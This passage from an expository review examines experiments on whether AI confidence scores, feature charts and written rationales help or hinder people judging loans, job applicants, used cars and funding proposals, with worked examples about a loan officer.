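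This pattern is the reverse of the loan procedure, which gives the officer a fuller explanation for B than for A. But the evidence for the pattern is weak. The best of these results are barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also chose the cases so that the AI was right half the time, at both high and low confidence. People therefore couldn't use a score of 75% to 90% to judge whether a forecast was right, and the reasons may have helped mainly by distracting them from a misleading number.

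Even that doesn't fully account for the poor result when people saw no explanations, since someone who followed every high-confidence forecast would have been right half the time. People must have rejected right forecasts more readily than wrong ones, perhaps because some of the price charts happened to suggest the wrong decision.

### Loans and job applications

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) used a task much like the loan officer's. They asked 288 people, most with little experience of lending, to accept or reject eight real loan applications. One group had no AI. A second saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence and its overall accuracy of 83%. The other four groups saw all of this plus one type of reason each: similar applicants, a chart of contributions, a rule or counterfactuals. The experiment can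 therefore show what reasons add to a confidence score, but not what effect reasons have without a score.

People were more likely to agree with a recommendation when its confidence score was high (about 3.4 times the odds compared with a low score), and they found the decision easier. None of the explanations had a clear effect on accuracy. Charts and counterfactuals came closest, but neither met the significance threshold, which the researchers had made strict because they were testing several hypotheses.

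However, the high scores were misleading here too. Cau and Spano had deliberately included extra mistakes to study overreliance. The AI was right in two of its four high-confidence recommendations and three of its four low-confidence ones. Anyone who followed every high-confidence recommendation and rejected all the others would have got three of the eight loans right, while copying the AI would have given five. People who relied more on the high scores were doing what a designer would want if the scores were calibrated, but these were not.

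The scores were also on an unusual scale. The researchers calculated them from the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly its predictions are spread, and the low scores ran from 9% to 43%. A confidence score in the usual sense can't fall below 50% when there are only two outcomes, so someone who took "accept, 30% confident" literally would conclude that the AI expected "reject" to be right.

The most encouraging result for reasons comes from an exploratory analysis. Cau and Spano report that counterfactuals improved accuracy overall but tended to reduce it when the AI was right, and they suggest that counterfactuals can confuse people in those cases. Their regression can be read more simply, as showing that counterfactuals helped when the AI was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right. In the usual interpretation, the coefficient for counterfactuals when the AI was wrong is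 +0.87, which more than doubles the odds of a correct decision. When the AI was right, an adjustment of −0.84 reduces the effect to 0.03.

Counterfactuals may have helped people reject bad advice without making them reject good advice, as a calibrating explanation should. This evidence is tentative, because each person saw only three wrong recommendations and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. People also found counterfactuals harder to understand than charts.

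In a second paper, Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, combined part of the loan data with data from a similar experiment on screening job applicants, for a total of 242 people. They compared local explanations, which give the contributions in the case at hand, with model-centric ones, such as rules that summarise how the model works. For the cases in which the AI was right, their regression implies roughly these rates of correct decisions:

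| | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model-centric explanation | 49% | 73% |
| Local explanation | 59% | 81% |

In this table, accuracy is more than 20 points higher when the model's confidence is high, and 8 to 10 points higher when people see a local explanation. Cau and Spano call confidence the strongest predictor of accuracy. But the table covers only correct recommendations, so an explanation that merely persuaded people to accept the recommendation would produce the same improvement. The high-confidence cases may also have been easier for people to judge, and no group saw these recommendations without a confidence score.

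Cau and Spano report results for wrong recommendations only when the AI's confidence was low, which leaves 133 decisions. In these decisions, local explanations seemed to reduce overreliance among people with a low need for cognition (how much someone enjoys effortful thinking) and to increase it among people with a high one. Cau and Spano suggest that the more analytical people may have thought about the reasons for longer and persuaded themselves that the AI was right.

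The size of this effect is uncertain. The paper reports overreliance of 11% to 28%, depending on the group, but its regression implies more than 60% for the hiring task. In the full loan study, need for cognition made no significant difference to accuracy.

### How the results compare

| Task | What the researchers compared | Accuracy | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, Zhang and colleagues | Score or no score | No significant change | Not reported separately |
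| Income, Zhang and colleagues | Chart, score or neither | No significant change | Not reported separately |
| Digits, Cau and colleagues | Three styles or none, without a score | Lower with examples and rules when the AI was certain | Higher with examples |
| Reviews, Cau and colleagues | Three styles or none, without a score | No significant change | More agreement with all styles when the AI was uncertain |
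| Stocks, Cau and colleagues | Three styles or none, with a score | Higher with highlights and rules when confidence was high | Possibly higher with highlights and rules when confidence was low |
| Loans, Cau and Spano | Four styles or none, with a score | No clear change | Possibly lower with counterfactuals |
| Loans and hiring, Cau and Spano | Local or model-centric, with a score | Higher with local explanations when the AI was right | Depended on the person |

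Only the first two rows come from an experiment that added a score to a recommendation and measured the difference. The last three rows cover reasons shown alongside a score. In the stock and loan experiments, the researchers chose cases where a high score did not make a right answer more likely. These experiments show that people respond strongly to a high score, but not how well people would do if high scores did indicate right answers, or what reasons would add to such scores.

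A high score may also reduce the attention people pay to the reasons. In the loan study, Cau and Spano asked participants to rank what had mattered to their decision. The facts about the applicant always came first. When confidence was low, the explanation and the information about the AI (its recommendation, confidence and accuracy) tied for second. When confidence was high, the explanation fell to third. The stock traders put the explanation last at both levels.

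People don't always know what influenced them, so these rankings are only a rough guide. If they are right, though, an officer would pay the least attention to the reasons in cases like A's. Suppose the system had recorded A's debt as $10,000 when it was really $100,000. The score would still be 96%, and the officer could catch the mistake only by reading the reason "much less debt than average" and comparing it with what she knew about A.

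## When do reasons make people accept wrong recommendations?

Reading the reason helps the officer catch the mistake in A's debt only if she compares the reason with something else, and people often don't make such comparisons. In some recent experiments, people who saw reasons gave answers closer to the AI's, even when it was wrong or had less information than they did.

### Knowledge that only the user has

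The reason "B's debt counts strongly against approval" accurately describes what the model did, but it leaves out B's nursing degree, which only the officer knows about.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether people rely less on knowledge the AI lacks after reading its reasoning. Their 752 online participants played hiring managers. Each candidate was rated from 1 to 5 on education and experience. In half the rounds, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which the AI never saw. This rating stood for what a manager learns by meeting someone.

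The researchers determined who should be hired with a logistic model that gave education a weight of 1, experience 1.2 and fit 1.5. The AI therefore lacked the most important fact. Take a candidate with 4 for education, 4 for experience and 1 for fit, and suppose that someone with 3 for everything has an even chance. The sum is

1 × 1 + 1.2 × 1 + 1.5 × (−2) = −0.8

which gives a probability of 31%. Anyone who assumed an average fit would get a sum of 2.2 and a probability of 90%. "Hire, because of strong education and experience" would then be bad advice supported by two true statements.

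Participants judged 20 candidates without the fit rating and then 20 with it. Before the second half, the researchers told them that the AI did not have the rating. For each candidate, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Each correct answer earned 7.5 cents. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, another saw a line of reasoning produced with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a third saw three lines of reasoning that all ended in the same recommendation.

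| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without the fit rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, with the fit rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the fit rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups used the private knowledge to some extent, since their agreement with the AI fell and their accuracy rose. But in the second half, when the researchers had set up the task so that people could be more accurate than the AI, people who saw reasoning agreed with it about four points more often than people who saw none. Three lines of reasoning persuaded people no more than one did. Perhaps seeing any reasoning was enough, which the researchers could have tested by showing another group reasoning that contained no useful information.

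Chen and colleagues measured each group's gain in accuracy relative to its own accuracy in the first half. Following the AI more closely had slightly raised accuracy in that half, so the smaller gain is partly due to a higher starting point. The agreement rates are stronger evidence of persuasion than these gains, although they combine agreement with right and wrong recommendations.

The effect occurred even though participants had given their own answer before seeing the AI's and knew what information the AI lacked. However, they heard about the missing rating only before the second half began. An explanation could repeat the warning when it is relevant, for example "The model has the total of B's debt but not what B spent it on". Chen and colleagues go further and suggest systems that ask users what they know before recommending anything.

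### Charts that add weight to a wrong score

In Chen and colleagues' study, participants could not have found the problem by checking the AI's statements about education and experience. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) instead gave people reasons that conflicted with a document on the same page.

Researchers asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an algorithm. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features had affected the score: work experience, type of education, final grade, Microsoft Office skills and English. When a score was too low, the researchers also made the bars too negative.

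For one applicant, the chart showed a strongly negative bar for the final grade and a negative bar for English, although the CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English. Hunsicker and colleagues expected such conflicts to make people doubt the score.

The measure of reliance was the distance between the participant's rating and the algorithm's score. It averaged 14.7 points for accurate scores and 26.9 for wrongly low ones, so people noticed that something was wrong. But participants who saw charts stayed significantly closer to the wrong scores than those who didn't. For accurate scores, the charts made no significant difference.

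The effect was small. The correlation between having a chart and distance from the wrong scores was −0.17, so having a chart accounted for about 3% of the variation in that distance between people. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis, although the researchers had noted in advance that explanations might convince people instead of informing them. All the wrong scores were too low, and the results might differ for scores that are too high.

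Participants with charts felt they understood the algorithm better (3.04 compared with 2.58 on a five-point scale), but they did not report more trust in it or find its wrong scores more surprising. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people may see the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is trustworthy, or that feeling they understand the system may be enough to keep them near its score. The second suggestion fits the results slightly better, since trust did not rise. The researchers also think people used the score as an anchor, a starting number from which they adjusted too little. The bars may have given them more numbers to stay close to.

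The same thing could happen with a loan. If someone mistypes A's $10,000 debt as $100,000, its contribution changes from +1.0 to −3.5 and the probability of repayment falls to 21%. The model then recommends declining A, and the typing error produces by far the longest bar on the chart. An officer could easily take that bar as the best evidence for the recommendation, when it is the one she most needs to check.

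### Trust and felt responsibility

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) looked for the thoughts that lead from an explanation to a wrong decision. They asked 200 online participants whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. The participants got advice from a random forest that was 98% accurate on test data, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was wrong for half the cars. About half the participants also saw SHAP values, which showed how each feature had affected the estimate.

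After seeing the AI's advice, participants changed an average of 1.0 right answers to wrong ones and 0.6 wrong answers to right ones. They got no feedback on how well they were doing. Afterwards, they rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcome.

The researchers then estimated how these ratings were related to changes from right to wrong. For the indirect routes, they multiplied the strength of one link by the strength of the next:

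| Route from clearer reasoning to wrong changes | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | | −0.255 |
| Through belief in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 | +0.211 |
| Through responsibility assigned to the AI | 0.664 × 0.327 | +0.217 |
| Total | | +0.173 |

Among people who rated the AI equally competent and responsible, those who found its reasoning clearer changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. But people who found the reasoning clearer also tended to think the AI was more competent and responsible, and both beliefs were associated with more changes from right to wrong. For changes from wrong to right, neither the direct effect of clarity nor its indirect effects through these two beliefs were significant.

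If explanations make users feel less responsible, that is a problem for the argument of Baum and colleagues, who wanted reasons partly so that someone like Herbert could be held responsible. Matschak and colleagues argue that people check their decisions more carefully when they expect to have to justify them. If an explanation makes it seem that the system made the decision, Herbert may feel less need to check, even though he now knows enough to be blamed.

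However, the evidence for this mechanism is only correlational. The researchers assigned explanations at random, but people formed their own views of the AI's clarity, competence and responsibility, and reported them after the task. Someone who had often given in to the AI might have called it competent to make sense of doing so.

The direct comparison between the groups is also much weaker than it looks in the table. The correlation between seeing explanations and making wrong changes was only 0.105, or about 0.3 extra wrong changes per person over 12 cars. In a sample of 200, that could be chance. The experiment therefore suggests how explanations might increase overreliance, but doesn't establish that they did.

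Matschak and colleagues propose several safeguards, such as reminding users that the decision is theirs and asking them to justify any change to the AI's answer. They did not test these safeguards, and a user who can copy the AI's own reasons into the justification might not think any harder.

### Written rationales and rejected proposals

These online participants had little at stake. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, which funds social entrepreneurs. The 228 evaluators were 156 students and 72 MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates. They decided which of 48 real proposals for improving access to health care should go on to the next round, with a timer set to two and a half minutes for each.

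GPT-4 recommended passing or rejecting each proposal on five criteria. Evaluators worked without the AI, with its recommendations alone, or with recommendations and rationales of around 200 words. Each person experienced two of these three conditions. The table shows how often their decisions matched GPT-4's, including when they could not see them:

| GPT-4's recommendation | Without the AI | Recommendation alone | With rationale |
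|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject | 38% | About 60% | About 65% |
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Most of the increase came from the recommendation itself. The rationales added to it only when GPT-4 recommended rejection, and mainly when the criterion was subjective, such as whether the proposal was good enough to deserve a reviewer's time. Evaluators followed these subjective rejections 12 percentage points more often when GPT-4 gave a rationale. When it rejected a proposal on objective grounds, such as not having reached at least the prototype stage, the rationale made no significant difference.

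The effects were similar for experts and students, so specialist knowledge did not protect people. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports a similar concern, that adding explanations might do more harm than good in some situations. It draws on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and laypeople looked at images of skin.

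A rationale is useful when it persuades people to reject bad proposals, so it matters how many good ones it also leads them to reject. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later conference paper by the same researchers, covers 3,002 decisions. Evaluators who had AI help, with or without rationales, made better decisions than those who had none, but rationales brought no further improvement. According to the abstract, rationales "may increase" the rejection of promising but unconventional proposals.

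According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a newer version of the paper makes the stronger claim that rationales substantially increased the number of proposals that evaluators rejected but an independent panel of experts thought should go through. Wright does not give the size of the increase. These rejections are also "wrongful" only in the panel's judgement, not as measured by an outcome such as loan repayment.

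The conference paper attributes the extra agreement to the rationales being persuasive and consistent across criteria. All five assessments came from GPT-4 reading the same proposal, so a misreading could affect every one of them, even though their consistency can seem like independent confirmation. A language model's rationale also need not reflect how the model reached its recommendation, so a convincing rationale is weak evidence that the recommendation is right.

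Converting GPT-4's scores into recommendations removed another warning sign by hiding how close each proposal was to the cutoff. A proposal had to score at least 75% on every criterion, a cutoff the researchers chose so that more than half would fail. One that scored 70% on a single criterion therefore received the same "reject" as one that scored 10%. Lane and colleagues warn that these scores are not true probabilities, so basing the wording of the rationales on them might not have helped.

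### The cost of checking

People may over-rely on AI because checking its advice takes more effort than they think it is worth. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* attributes this explanation to the researcher Vasconcelos. It discusses an experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. People could check the AI by doing the reading task themselves or by studying the summary and explanation, which was just as hard. Vasconcelos was therefore not surprised that people accepted the AI's answer without looking into the explanation. She expects people to engage more when an explanation is simpler than the task.

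The idea can be written as an inequality. Checking is worthwhile if

chance that the recommendation is wrong × chance that the check finds the mistake × value of correcting it > cost of the check

A calibrated confidence score helps with the first term. A good reason raises the second term or reduces the effort of checking by pointing the user to a fact she can quickly compare with a document, but a long rationale may do neither.

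The inequality also shows how little some experiments pay people to check. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a correct answer was worth 7.5 cents. If the AI is wrong in one case in five and a check always finds the mistake, each check is worth 1.5 cents on average. That is about five seconds' pay for someone who values their time at $10 an hour. It might be sensible for this person to accept the advice after a glance, but not for a loan officer whose mistake could cost the lender thousands of dollars.

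However, higher stakes do not always make people look at the reasons. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers reviewing real requests for $10,000 loans. They could choose to see why an AI had flagged one borrower as riskier than another, which might have revealed an influence of race or gender. They often chose not to, most often when their bonuses depended on repayment. They were probably not just avoiding effort. Someone who learns that a profitable recommendation depends on race has to choose between the bonus and their conscience, and can avoid that choice by not looking.

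*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) gives another account of why explanations had done little to reduce overreliance. It draws on dual-process theory, which holds that people mostly use fast mental shortcuts and only sometimes reason slowly and carefully. On this view, people may never consider whether to check a recommendation. Designers would then have to make checking easier and also interrupt the shortcut, for example by requiring people to give their own answer before they see the AI's.

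The newer experiments do not fit either account perfectly. Hunsicker and colleagues put the CV and the chart on the same page, so checking was fairly easy, yet charts kept people closer to wrong scores. Chen and colleagues required participants to give a first answer, and reasoning still made them agree with the AI more. The missing fact was also on the screen, so participants didn't have to search for it.

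### What makes a reason checkable

The most direct evidence that checking matters comes from Lane and colleagues' comparison of objective and subjective criteria. An evaluator who reads that a proposal has no prototype can look for one in the application, but one who reads that it is not good enough has nothing comparable to look for. It was on the subjective criteria that rationales changed decisions. The mouse-tracking data also suggest that checking matters. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a rationale.

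This evidence is limited because the researchers didn't assign proposals to objective or subjective rejection at random, and people may have been less sure about the proposals rejected on subjective grounds to begin with. Evaluators who already disagreed with GPT-4 may also have clicked more to find support for their view.

Hunsicker and colleagues' charts may not be a counterexample, because they were hard to check even though people had all the information they needed. A bar shows a feature's effect but not its value. To see that a negative bar for the final grade was wrong, participants had to find the grade in the CV, work out that it was above average and conclude that it should have counted in the applicant's favour. "The final grade is below average" would have been easier to refute. For the same reason, "A's debt of $100,000 counts strongly against approval" is easier to check than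 a bar labelled "Debt −3.5". An officer who has just read a bank statement for $10,000 would probably notice the error in the sentence. But nobody has shown that this wording would have reversed the result, and people might have trusted the sentence just as they trusted the bar.

A check also has to help people judge whether the recommendation is right. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes a study in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI when its explanations highlighted gender instead of features relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. A model can use gender and still be right about a particular person. People may have good moral reasons to object to such a model, as in April's case, but they can't tell which of its recommendations are wrong just by finding the bias.

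Explanations can also leave reliance unchanged, as they did when Spillner and colleagues asked people to predict whether students would graduate. Reasons can reduce overreliance even when people can't check whether the model used them. The arguments that Li and colleagues selected for each case, for example, made people follow fewer of a random forest's wrong recommendations.

In the loan procedure, C's explanation is the easiest to check, because a bank statement would settle the one doubtful fact. The officer can confirm the job and the debt in B's explanation but not the word "strongly", just as she can't confirm "almost certainly" from A's file. She has to trust such words unless the lender compares them with the outcomes of many past loans.
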